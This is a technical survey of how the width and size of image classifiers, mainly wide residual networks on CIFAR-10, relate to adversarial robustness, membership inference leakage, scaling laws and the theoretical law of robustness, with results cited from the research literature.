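# Network size, accuracy, robustness and privacy: when larger networks resist attacks better and leak more

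## How a network's size, its robustness and its leakage are measured

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. These probabilities depend on the network's parameters, often millions of numbers that are adjusted during training. For each labelled picture in the training set, a training program computes a loss, which is small when the correct label gets a high probability, and then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The network's natural accuracy is the share of pictures it labels correctly in a test set that was not used in training.

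The builder of a network chooses how many parameters it has. That choice affects the network's accuracy, how easily somebody can fool it with a slightly altered picture, and how easily somebody can work out, from the finished network alone, which pictures were in the training set. Much of the research on these effects uses wide residual networks and CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

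### Size

Image networks consist largely of convolutional layers. Such a layer slides small filters, usually 3 by 3 pixels, over a stack of grids, and each filter produces one new grid, or channel. Very deep stacks of these layers are hard to train. A residual network eases the difficulty with shortcuts: each block of layers computes only a correction, which the network adds to the block's own input x,

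output = x + F(x, W),

where W stands for the block's parameters. Early residual networks were thin and very deep, some with a thousand layers. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, tried fewer layers with many more channels in each. Their networks start with one layer of 16 channels and continue with three groups of blocks that have 16s, 32s and 64s channels. The number s is the widening factor, or simply the width, and s = 1 gives back the thin original. The name WRN-28-10 means 28 convolutional layers and a width of 10, hence groups of 160, 320 and 640 channels.

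A network's parameters grow with the square of its width, because widening multiplies both the input and output channels of each layer, but only in proportion to its depth. A 3×3 layer has nine weights for each pair of input and output channels, so a layer from 64 channels to 64 has 9 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights. At width 10, the layer has ten times as many input and output channels, so it has 9 × 640 × 640 = 3,686,400 weights, a hundred times as many. Zagoruyko and Komodakis report 0.6, 2.2, 8.9 and 35.7 million parameters for their 40-layer networks at widths 1, 2, 4 and 8, which is about four times as many with each doubling of width.

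Researchers want to vary capacity, meaning how complicated a function a network can fit. They can't measure it directly, so they count parameters, which can mislead. A 40-layer network of width 8, with 35.7 million parameters, mislabelled 4.66% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, while a 22-layer network of the same width, with 17.2 million, mislabelled 4.38%. Test error doesn't measure capacity either, but the comparison shows that doubling the parameters need not reduce test error. Zagoruyko and Komodakis suspected that in very deep networks the training signal can bypass many blocks through the shortcuts, so those blocks learn little. Stopping training early or distorting the training pictures also limits which functions training reaches, without removing any parameters.

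### Robustness

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that the network mislabels it. Researchers limit how much any pixel may change to a value ε, usually 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Pixel intensities run from 0 to 255, so a pixel at 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108, a change that people hardly notice. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within the limit.

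The standard way to search for such alterations is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of both attack and defence. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to the picture, which gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. Then the attacker takes a step that way and repeats:

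x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y)) ].

Here x(t) is the picture after t steps, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and α the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount. The projection Π moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to the edge of the allowed range. With a common setting of ten steps of 0.007 each and ε = 0.031, a pixel that always moved the same way would travel more than twice the permitted distance without the projection.

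Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem,

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where δ is the alteration. In practice the program attacks each batch of training pictures with projected gradient descent, then updates the parameters on the attacked pictures instead of the originals. The inner maximum is in principle intractable, since the loss has many separate peaks. When Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points around single pictures, though, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

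Increasing robustness reduces natural accuracy. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the conflict with inputs that are numbers between 0 and 1, whose correct label flips every time the number increases by ε. A classifier that follows the labels exactly has perfect natural accuracy, but an attacker can push every input across a flip, so its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that gives every input the same label is right half the time, with or without an attack.

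Their remedy, TRADES, splits the loss into a part for accuracy and a part for robustness:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · maximum over allowed x′ of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) ).

Here f(x) is the network's list of probabilities for the original picture and f(x′) is its list for the attacked one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two lists are the same and grows as they differ more. The robustness term therefore penalizes only changes in the prediction under attack. It doesn't use the label, so unlabelled pictures can contribute to it. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 for a small residual network on CIFAR-10, natural accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72% and robust accuracy rose from 26.53% to 50.64%.

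A weight of 6 became the recommended setting for CIFAR-10, and *SORA* (2026) still uses it. A large λ means a weak emphasis on robustness in the original, but a strong one in some later work, such as *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization* (2021), which writes λ directly in front of the robustness term.

Any figure for robust accuracy is an upper limit, because a better attack can only lower it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed how much the robustness of published defences had been overestimated. Projected gradient descent can stall when the network gives the correct label a probability of almost exactly 1, because the gradient is then so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving the attacker no direction in which to move.

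Their replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- projected gradient descent on the usual loss, with a step size that adjusts itself;
- the same method on a loss that does not change when the network's raw scores are rescaled;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest alteration that changes the label;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and proceeds by random search.

AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as robust only if all four fail. Across 49 models from published defences, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and by more than ten percentage points in 13. One defence fell from 31.4% to zero. Adversarially trained networks lost much less: the Mądry network dropped from 47.04% to 44.04% and the TRADES network from 56.43% to 53.08%. Relying on the conjecture about gradient attacks therefore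 made robust accuracy about three points too high for these two networks, an error that is tolerable but large enough to reorder a close ranking.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that AutoAttack is now the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference leaderboard for robust models. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 RobustBench models for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that a wide residual network, WRN-94-16, ranks first.

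### Leakage

In a membership inference attack, someone who has a record, such as a photograph and its label, tries to work out whether it was in a network's training set. Learning this can itself cause harm. For example, if a hospital trained the network on its patients' records, finding that a person's record was in the training set reveals that they were a patient there.

The simplest attack uses only the network's loss on each picture. Training lowers the loss on the training pictures, so they tend to have a lower loss than new ones. The attacker picks a threshold and guesses that every picture with a loss below it was in the training set. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the network's confidence, meaning the probability it gives the correct label, so setting a maximum loss is equivalent to setting a minimum confidence.

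Although this method is crude, it can detect leakage that more complex attacks miss. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, re-tested two defences whose designers had reported an attack accuracy of about 50%, no better than guessing. The designers had used specially trained neural networks as attackers. Song and Mittal used simple thresholds of this kind, some set separately for each class, and reached between 58.6% and 74.2%.

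Scoring such attacks calls for a baseline. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, define a game in which a coin toss decides whether the attacker receives a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same population. Guessing wins half the time, so they rescale the attacker's accuracy into a membership advantage:

advantage = 2 × accuracy − 1 = true positive rate − false positive rate.

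The true positive rate is the share of members that the attacker correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker flags by mistake. The attacker's advantage is the first rate minus the second, so it is 0 for random guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always right. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) reached an attack accuracy of 75.67% against an adversarially trained wide residual network on CIFAR-10. That gives an advantage of 2 × 0.7567 − 1, or 51.34%, compared with 14.86% for the same kind of network after ordinary training. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy, so the figures describe a well-informed attacker.

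Advantage is an average over all records, so it can miss what matters most to the people in the data, which is whether an attacker can be certain about any of them. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two hypothetical attackers. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about the rest, while the other has a 50.05% chance of being right about any user. Their average accuracy is the same, but only the first attacker is dangerous.

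The loss threshold is a poor attack by this standard. Against a CIFAR-10 network with 92% test accuracy, it was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where its guesses of membership should have been most reliable. Easy pictures have a low loss whether or not the network trained on them. The attack recognises non-members well, since a picture with a very high loss was almost certainly not in the training set.

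For this reason privacy researchers have, since 2022, increasingly reported the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, typically 0.1% or 0.001%. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues does well on this measure because it judges each picture against that picture's own history:

1. The attacker trains many reference models, 256 in the main experiments, on random halves of a pool of data, so that each picture is in the training set of half of them.
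2. For the picture in question, the attacker collects the confidence p of every reference model and converts it to log(p / (1 − p)), a scale on which the values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the models that trained on the picture and another to the models that did not.
4. The attacker queries the target network, converts its confidence in the same way, and divides the height of the "in" curve at that value by the height of the "out" curve. A ratio above a threshold means "member", and the threshold sets the false positive rate.

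On CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the loss threshold found 0.0% of members and LiRA found 8.4%. With 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members, LiRA therefore correctly identified about 2,100 members and wrongly flagged 25 non-members. The two attacks were much closer in average accuracy, at 59.4% and 63.8%. Among plain convolutional networks and among wide residual networks of widths 1, 2 and 10, the larger networks were easier to attack. Some networks with identical gaps between training and test accuracy differed a hundredfold in vulnerability, so the gap alone does not determine how vulnerable a network is.

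LiRA figures depend heavily on how the target was trained, and they assume an attacker with plenty of resources. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network with stronger image distortions and other standard measures against overfitting. LiRA's true positive rate at 0.1% false positives dropped from 10.27% to 2.72%, and test accuracy rose slightly, from 93.63% to 94.09%. A comparison between a narrow network and a wide one therefore means little unless both were trained the same way. Jebreel and colleagues also point out that members are usually rare. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, an attack with the 8.4% rate above correctly identifies 84 members and wrongly flags 99 non-members in every 100,000 people.

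Reference models serve a second purpose. The memorisation score, which goes back to work by Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang, describes a single training example and not a single network:

score = Pr[correct label | example in the training set] − Pr[correct label | example left out].

The probabilities are taken over repeated training runs with different random choices, so researchers estimate them by training many networks on random subsets of the data. A typical photograph of a truck might be classified correctly 99% of the time with the example in the training set and 98% without it, a score of 0.01. A truck mislabelled "bird" might get that label 95% of the time with the example and 2% without it, a score of 0.93, because nothing else in the data supports that label. Such examples also leak more. When Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 randomly labelled pictures to the CIFAR-10 training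 set, the "in" and "out" curves for those pictures were much further apart than for ordinary ones.

Attacks can show that a network leaks but never that it doesn't. Differential privacy works from the other side, as a guarantee about the training procedure, which engineers usually obtain by adding noise to the gradients. For any two training sets S and S′ that differ in one record, and any set Y of possible trained networks, it requires

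Pr[training on S gives a network in Y] ≤ e^(privacy budget) × Pr[training on S′ gives a network in Y].

A small privacy budget makes the two probabilities nearly equal, so an attacker can learn almost nothing about any one record from the finished network. Yeom and colleagues proved that the membership advantage is at most e^(privacy budget) − 1, which is informative only for budgets below about 0.69. The definition also caps the true positive rate at e^(privacy budget) times the false positive rate. With a budget of 1 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, no attacker can find more than 0.27% of members. With a budget of 8 and the same false positive rate, the cap is far above 100% and so sets no limit. However, Carlini and colleagues had preliminary evidence that even guarantees too loose to be meaningful in theory might stop LiRA at low false positive rates.

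## Wider residual networks under adversarial training, from 2017 to today

Adversarial training is harder for a network than ordinary training because, to withstand every attack on a training picture, the network must correctly label a whole region of pictures around it. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, one for each colour of each pixel, and the pictures that an attacker can reach by changing each number by at most ε form a box around the original.

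Mądry and colleagues used a geometric argument to claim that robustness takes a larger network. A straight line may separate two classes of points on a sheet of paper but cut through some of the squares drawn around those points. The corners on the wrong side of the line are adversarial examples. A boundary that goes around every square has to bend much more than the line, so a network needs more capacity to draw it. The problem is much worse in 3,072 dimensions, where a corner of the box around a picture is about 55 times (the square root of 3,072) as far from the picture as the middle of a face is.

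### The 2017 capacity experiment

Mądry and colleagues first tested the argument on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They started with a network that had two convolutional layers, of 2 and 4 filters, followed by a fully connected layer of 64 units. They repeatedly doubled all three numbers until the network had 32 filters, 64 filters and 1,024 units. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the usual limit on CIFAR-10.

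They trained each size in three ways: on unaltered pictures, on pictures attacked with projected gradient descent, and on pictures attacked with the fast gradient sign method. The fast gradient sign method is projected gradient descent with a single step, which moves every pixel by the full ε.

When trained against the multi-step attack, the smallest networks gave every picture the same label, although they could learn to classify digits accurately from unaltered pictures. Mądry and colleagues attributed this to limited capacity, arguing that a small network has to give up accuracy on unaltered pictures to gain any robustness.

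The loss function explains the collapse. A network that ignores its input and gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10% has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, on every picture, and no attacker can raise it. A small network that labels the original digits correctly has a simple boundary that cuts through many boxes. The attacker finds the corners on the wrong side, where the network may be confident of a wrong label and the loss may be far above 2.30. If the network can't bend its boundary around the boxes, it can reach a lower loss by ignoring the input. Networks with enough capacity did not collapse. After adversarial training, a network with 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 units kept 98.8% natural accuracy and had 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack tried. After ordinary training, the same design had 6.4% accuracy under the one-step attack.

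On CIFAR-10 they compared only two sizes, a residual network and a version with layers ten times as wide, which means roughly a hundred times the parameters. Their results, with test accuracy in per cent, were:

| Training | Network | Unaltered pictures | One-step attack | Multi-step attack | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Simple | 92.7 | 27.5 | 0.8 | 0.00357 |
| Natural | Wide | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 | 0.00371 |
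| One-step | Simple | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 | 0.0115 |
| One-step | Wide | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.00557 |
| Multi-step | Simple | 79.4 | 51.7 | 43.7 | 1.11 |
| Multi-step | Wide | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 | 0.0218 |

The multi-step training used seven steps of 2/255 each. The wide network scored 45.8% against a test attack with 20 such steps and 50.0% against one with seven.

One-step training failed at both sizes. The networks were more accurate on attacked pictures than on unaltered ones (95.1% against 90.3% for the wide network), which should be impossible if the attack does any harm. The attacker uses the correct label to compute the alteration, and a single step produces such a regular pattern that the network can learn to infer the label from it. Researchers call this label leaking. Both networks scored zero against the multi-step attack, so extra capacity doesn't help a network trained on too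 weak an attack.

The last column is the best evidence for the boundary argument. After natural training the two losses were almost equal, so the simple network had enough capacity to fit unaltered pictures. On attacked pictures its loss stayed at 1.11, a probability of about 33% for the correct label. The wide network's loss fell to 0.0218, a probability of about 98%, so it had found a boundary around the training boxes that the simple network could not find.

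This fifty-fold drop in loss brought much smaller gains on the test set, where robust accuracy rose by only 2.1 points and natural accuracy by 7.9. The wide network fitted its attacked training pictures almost perfectly but still mislabelled more than half of the attacked test pictures. It had overfitted, and by then it was probably limited by too few training pictures rather than too few parameters.

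Two sizes also make a thin basis for a trend. A cleaner sweep on CIFAR-10 came a year later from Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, a paper about a different defence that included plain adversarial training as a baseline. They took a 20-layer residual network, multiplied its channels by 1.5, 2 and 4, and attacked each version with seven steps at 8/255:

| Width | Parameters | Natural accuracy, ordinary training | Under attack, ordinary training | Natural accuracy, adversarial training | Under attack, adversarial training |
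|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 million | 92.1% | 0.0% | 83.8% | 39.1% |
| 1.5 | 0.61 million | 93.5% | 0.0% | 85.8% | 42.0% |
| 2 | 1.07 million | 94.0% | 0.0% | 86.3% | 43.1% |
| 4 | 4.29 million | 94.0% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 46.1% |

Both kinds of accuracy rise with every increase in width, though each doubling adds less than the one before. A seven-step attack is fairly weak, so the figures in the last column are probably a few points too high. Adding depth improved accuracy less reliably. Going from 20 layers to 32 raised accuracy under attack from 39.1% to 42.1%, but at 56 layers it fell to 40.1%, even though the 56-layer network had more parameters than the 20-layer one at width 1.5.

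### The earlier sweep on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had varied the size of a much larger network a year before Mądry and colleagues, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). They trained Inception v3, a convolutional network by Google researchers, on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They multiplied the number of filters in every convolutional layer by a factor between 0.5 and 2, and at each size trained one network with adversarial training and one without.

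Accuracy on unaltered pictures (natural accuracy) rose with network size throughout, so higher accuracy under attack could simply reflect a better classifier. To allow for this, the researchers divided accuracy on attacked pictures by natural accuracy. A ratio of 1 means the attack does not reduce accuracy.

Without adversarial training, the ratio of adversarial to clean accuracy peaked at an intermediate network size. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that networks gain robustness with size until they are large enough to overfit in some respect. With adversarial training, the ratio kept rising up to the largest network tested, which was twice the normal width and had a ratio close to 1 for one-step attacks.

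Their adversarial training, however, used only one-step attacks. They avoided label leaking by stepping towards the label that the network considered least likely, which doesn't require the correct label. The network still had little protection against an attacker who took more steps. At a limit of 8/255, the adversarially trained network of normal size classified 74.5% of pictures correctly after a single step but only 3.0% after the iterated version of the same attack, compared with 1.8% for a network without adversarial training. Larger networks still tended to have a better ratio under iterated attacks, but none came near 1.

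Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step attacks, without benefit, and wondered whether much larger models were necessary. Mądry and colleagues did make models resist multi-step attacks by training on them, but they used far smaller images, so the two results don't really conflict.

### Size without adversarial training

In the 2017 table, the wide network did slightly better than the simple one under both attacks, even after natural training. Mądry and colleagues concluded that capacity alone helps, at least against one-step attacks. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) objected in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* that this robustness isn't real.

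They trained a network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers on unaltered pictures from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and widened it step by step. To keep natural accuracy out of the comparison, they attacked only the pictures that each network had classified correctly. Wider networks did clearly better against the one-step attack and projected gradient descent, but not against the Carlini-Wagner attack. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest alteration that changes the label, using the gap between the network's raw scores for the correct label and the others instead of the usual loss.

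Sun and colleagues then measured the gradients that the attacks rely on and found that the median gradient of the loss with respect to the image shrank as the network got wider. Gradient attacks therefore had a weaker signal to follow, though a different method could still find an alteration that fooled the network. Croce and Hein later traced many overestimates of robustness to the same kind of failure.

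In the sweep by Rakin and colleagues, ordinary training left accuracy at 0.0% at every width. They also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on two larger networks, with 4.3 million and 11.2 million parameters, and measured the average size of the alteration it needed. After ordinary training, this was 0.12 for both networks. After adversarial training, it was 1.97 for the smaller network and 2.39 for the larger one. The objection therefore holds for ordinary training but does not weaken the case for larger networks under adversarial training.

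A newer result looks like a counterexample. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares large pretrained image models and fits the average attack success rate, in per cent, to

141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(number of parameters).

Each tenfold increase in parameters lowers the success rate by about 13 points, apparently regardless of the training method. But the average covers random perturbations, geometric masks, overlaid objects and standard sets of corrupted or restyled pictures. None of these tests involves searching for the worst alteration of a particular picture, as measuring robust accuracy requires. A large network may well classify damaged pictures more accurately and still be defenceless against projected gradient descent.

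### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 since 2017

As of July 2026, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 75.28%, achieved by a WRN-94-16 from 2024 with a natural accuracy of 93.6%. According to *VanillaBench*, the leaderboard has no newer model. The 2017 wide network of Mądry and colleagues reaches 44.04% on the same test. Networks have grown a great deal since then, but size accounts for only part of the 31-point rise.

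| Network | Year | Extra training pictures | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10, Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| WRN-34-10, TRADES | 2019 | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| WRN-34-10, weight perturbation | 2020 | None | 85.36% | 56.17% |
| WRN-70-16 | 2020 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| WRN-28-10 | 2020 | Yes | 89.48% | 62.76% |
| WRN-70-16 | 2020 | Yes | 91.10% | 65.87% |
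| WRN-82-8 | 2024 | Yes, mostly generated | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| WRN-94-16 | 2024 | Yes, mostly generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| WRN-94-16, MeanSparse | 2024 | Yes, mostly generated | 93.6% | 75.28% |

Better training at a fixed size brought the first 12 points. The top three rows of the table, from RobustBench's late-2020 leaderboard, all describe a WRN-34-10 trained without extra data. The third used a method that perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* showed that plain adversarial training could match nearly all the newer algorithms of the time if it stopped before the network overfitted.

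The two WRN-70-16 networks of 2020, which came from the same research group, give the cleanest comparison of the effect of data. The extra pictures raised robust accuracy by 8.7 points and natural accuracy by 5.8. The group's results also give some idea of the effect of size. Without extra data, moving from its WRN-34-20, which reached 56.82% robust accuracy, to the larger WRN-70-16 gained 0.3 points. With extra data, moving from a WRN-28-10 to a WRN-70-16, which has about seven times as many parameters, gained 3.1. More parameters seem to help when there are enough pictures to fit them to, which agrees with the overfitting of the wide network in 2017. Both size comparisons change depth and width together, so they can't isolate width.

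### Scaling laws: how many parameters for how many pictures

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024), is the most systematic attempt to separate the effect of network size from that of data. It uses scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs that predict the loss from the size of the network and the amount of data. Researchers had already used such laws to plan the training of language models.

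Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight wide residual networks with between 6 and 316 million parameters, at widths of 4, 12 and 16 and depths from 28 to 82. CIFAR-10 has far too few pictures for such a study, so they produced between 5 and 100 million new ones per run with image generators. They measured the quality of the generated pictures by the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower the more closely the statistics of generated pictures match those of real ones. In nearly every case a network saw each picture only once. Their main formula is

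loss = A / N^p + B / D^q + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training pictures, and the remaining letters are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. The last term, E, remains whatever the size of either. Poorer pictures change both B and E.

The cost of a run limits the choice of N and D. It is about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, since both a larger network and another picture mean more work. A single update in adversarial training costs about nine times as much as an ordinary one, mainly because of the ten attack steps on every picture. For a fixed budget, doubling the network therefore means halving the number of pictures. Minimising the loss under this constraint gives the best split:

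N ∝ budget^0.48 and D ∝ budget^0.52.

With a hundred times the computing budget, one should train a network about nine times as large on about eleven times as many pictures. These proportions hold for high-quality generated pictures. For the crudest generator, a simpler fitting method gave exponents of 0.73 for network size and 0.27 for the number of pictures. Most of any additional budget should then go into parameters, because more bad pictures help little.

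By this standard the previous record holder, a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.69%, was too large. Bartoldson and colleagues spent the same training budget on a WRN-82-8, which is half as wide and has 79 million parameters, and trained it on correspondingly more images. It reached 71.59% with less than a third of the parameters. They also calculated that a network half the best size for a given budget needs only about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss, which is worthwhile for anyone who has to run the network afterwards.

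Their own record-setting network, a WRN-94-16, used a larger budget. It has about 365 million parameters, judging by the sizes of its shallower relatives, and it trained on 500 million samples drawn from about 300 million different generated pictures, with one real CIFAR-10 picture mixed in for every seven generated ones. It gained 2.1 points over the WRN-82-8. Network, data and training time all grew together, as the formula recommends, so the gain can't be attributed to size alone. Another of their networks reached 71.7% after training only on generated pictures, so the real pictures mattered little.

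The formula counts parameters without distinguishing width from depth. All the runs used the TRADES loss with a robustness weight of 5, but wide networks seem to need a heavier weight than narrow ones, so the study may understate how robust the widest networks can be.

The last 1.57 points of the record came from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which added no width, pictures or training. It froze the weights of the finished WRN-94-16 and inserted an operation before each activation function, the simple non-linear step that follows a layer. The operation replaces every value close to its channel's average with that average. These values are the most common and carry little information, so natural accuracy hardly changes, but an attacker loses many small variations to exploit.

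Part of the improvement could come from a weaker attack. The new operation is flat around the average, so its gradient there is zero and gradient attacks may stall. The random search in AutoAttack reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

### The predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues used their formula to estimate the limit of scaling. With unlimited perfect images and a network of unlimited size, the loss would fall to the constant E, which they converted into a robust accuracy of about 90%. They estimated that reaching this accuracy by scaling alone would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of the time. Their record run had used a little over 10²¹ operations.

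To find out why the limit isn't 100%, the researchers had three people and the language model GPT-4 label the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best network got wrong. If one assumes that people would have got all the other pictures right, their average accuracy over the whole attacked test set was 90.46%, almost exactly the predicted ceiling. The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid because they no longer matched their labels. In 39% of those, the attack had produced something that looked clearly like another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The rest showed nothing recognisable.

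The test used only three people, all from the research team, and the attack was designed against the network, so 90% may be too high for people facing an attack designed against human vision. Still, the test undermines the assumption behind the boxes in the 2017 argument, that every picture within 8/255 of a picture of a horse still shows a horse. Where that assumption fails, a boundary around the whole box is wrong, and more capacity only helps the network draw that wrong boundary. With the invalid pictures removed, the WRN-94-16 scored 79.49% before the MeanSparse step, and the estimate for people rose to 96.46%.

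## Whether width itself makes predictions stable

Recent record-setting networks grew in width, depth and training data together, so they don't show whether width alone makes predictions harder to change. Two results seem to conflict. A theorem implies that a small network that fits noisy data closely must react sharply to some small changes in its input, while a large one need not. In adversarial training experiments, wider networks trained with the same settings as narrower ones changed their predictions on slightly more pictures under attack.

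### The law of robustness

The theorem measures a function's sensitivity by its Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs, where ‖x − x′‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance. Suppose that a network separates two classes by giving positive values to one and negative values to the other. If it gives a picture the value 1, an attacker has to move the picture by at least 1/L to change the label. A small L therefore guarantees robustness, but a large L doesn't rule it out, because L describes the steepest place anywhere in the input space.

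Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, conjectured that a network with one hidden layer of k neurons that fits n generic points with random labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(n/k). About n/d neurons are enough to fit the points in d dimensions, but a smooth fit needs about n if the conjecture holds. For CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, those counts are about 16 and 50,000.

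Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a version that covers deep networks and most other functions with adjustable parameters. Let a function have p parameters, and let σ² be the average variance of the label once the input is known, which is the part of the label that no function of the input can predict. If

(1/n) · Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² ≤ σ² − τ

for some τ > 0, then with high probability

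Lipschitz constant of f ≥ constant · (τ/σ) · √(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. A function that beats the noise level in this way must have fitted some of the randomness in the training labels. Doing so smoothly takes about nd parameters, d times as many as doing it at all.

The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The labels contain some noise (σ² > 0). Without noise, the class might contain a smooth function that is always right, and no lower limit could hold.
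- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions: any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes almost the same value on nearly all inputs. Points spread evenly over a sphere have this property, and so do Gaussian distributions. A mixture of such distributions, for example one for each class, is also allowed.
- A small change in the parameters changes the function only a little, and no parameter is enormous.

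The proof starts with a single function f, chosen before the data is drawn, and labels of +1 or −1 set by coin tosses. The average value of f is at least 1 away from one of the two labels. By isoperimetry, the probability that f comes near that label on a random input is at most about e^(−d/L²). About half of the n points have that label, and f must come near it on all of them to fit the data, so, ignoring constants, the probability that it does is at most e^(−nd/L²).

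A network offers many functions to choose from. For a class of N functions, the chance that at least one fits is at most

N · e^(−nd/L²) = e^(log N − nd/L²).

Rounding each of the p parameters to a fine grid turns an infinite class into a finite one of N functions, with log N about p. The probability stays tiny unless p is at least about nd/L², or equivalently, L is at least about √(nd/p).

The grid is why the theorem assumes that parameters are not enormous. If a parameter could be any real number, its value could pick out one function from a huge catalogue, and that single parameter would be enough to fit the data smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke used this trick to build a three-layer network that escapes the law. The original conjecture for two layers set no limit on the weights, so their theorem left it open.

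*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the conjecture up to one logarithmic factor for ReLU networks, whose neurons output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Each neuron puts a kink in the function along a flat surface. Kinks on different surfaces can't cancel, so a function with Lipschitz constant L can have no kink sharper than 2L. The same function can therefore be written with moderate weights, however large the original ones are, and the counting argument applies again. The conjecture remains open for smooth activation functions beyond very small widths.

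The law is also close to the best possible. Bubeck and Sellke describe a function that places a smooth bump of height yᵢ around every training point and is zero elsewhere. Storing the n points and their labels takes n(d + 1) numbers, and the function's Lipschitz constant doesn't grow with n or d. But it would be useless as a classifier, because it outputs zero for nearly every new picture. Smoothness and a good fit to the training data therefore don't guarantee robust accuracy on test data.

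### CIFAR-10 as an example

For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the lower limit is √(154/0.4), or about 20, for a network with 0.4 million parameters (about the size of a WRN-28-1), and about 2 for one with 36 million (about the size of a WRN-28-10). Because the number of parameters grows with the square of the width, the limit is inversely proportional to the width.

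If the images are scaled to a length of about 1, a Lipschitz constant of 20 guarantees only that the label won't change within a distance of 0.05. A constant of 2 extends the guarantee to 0.5, which is large given that random points on a sphere of radius 1 are usually more than 1 apart.

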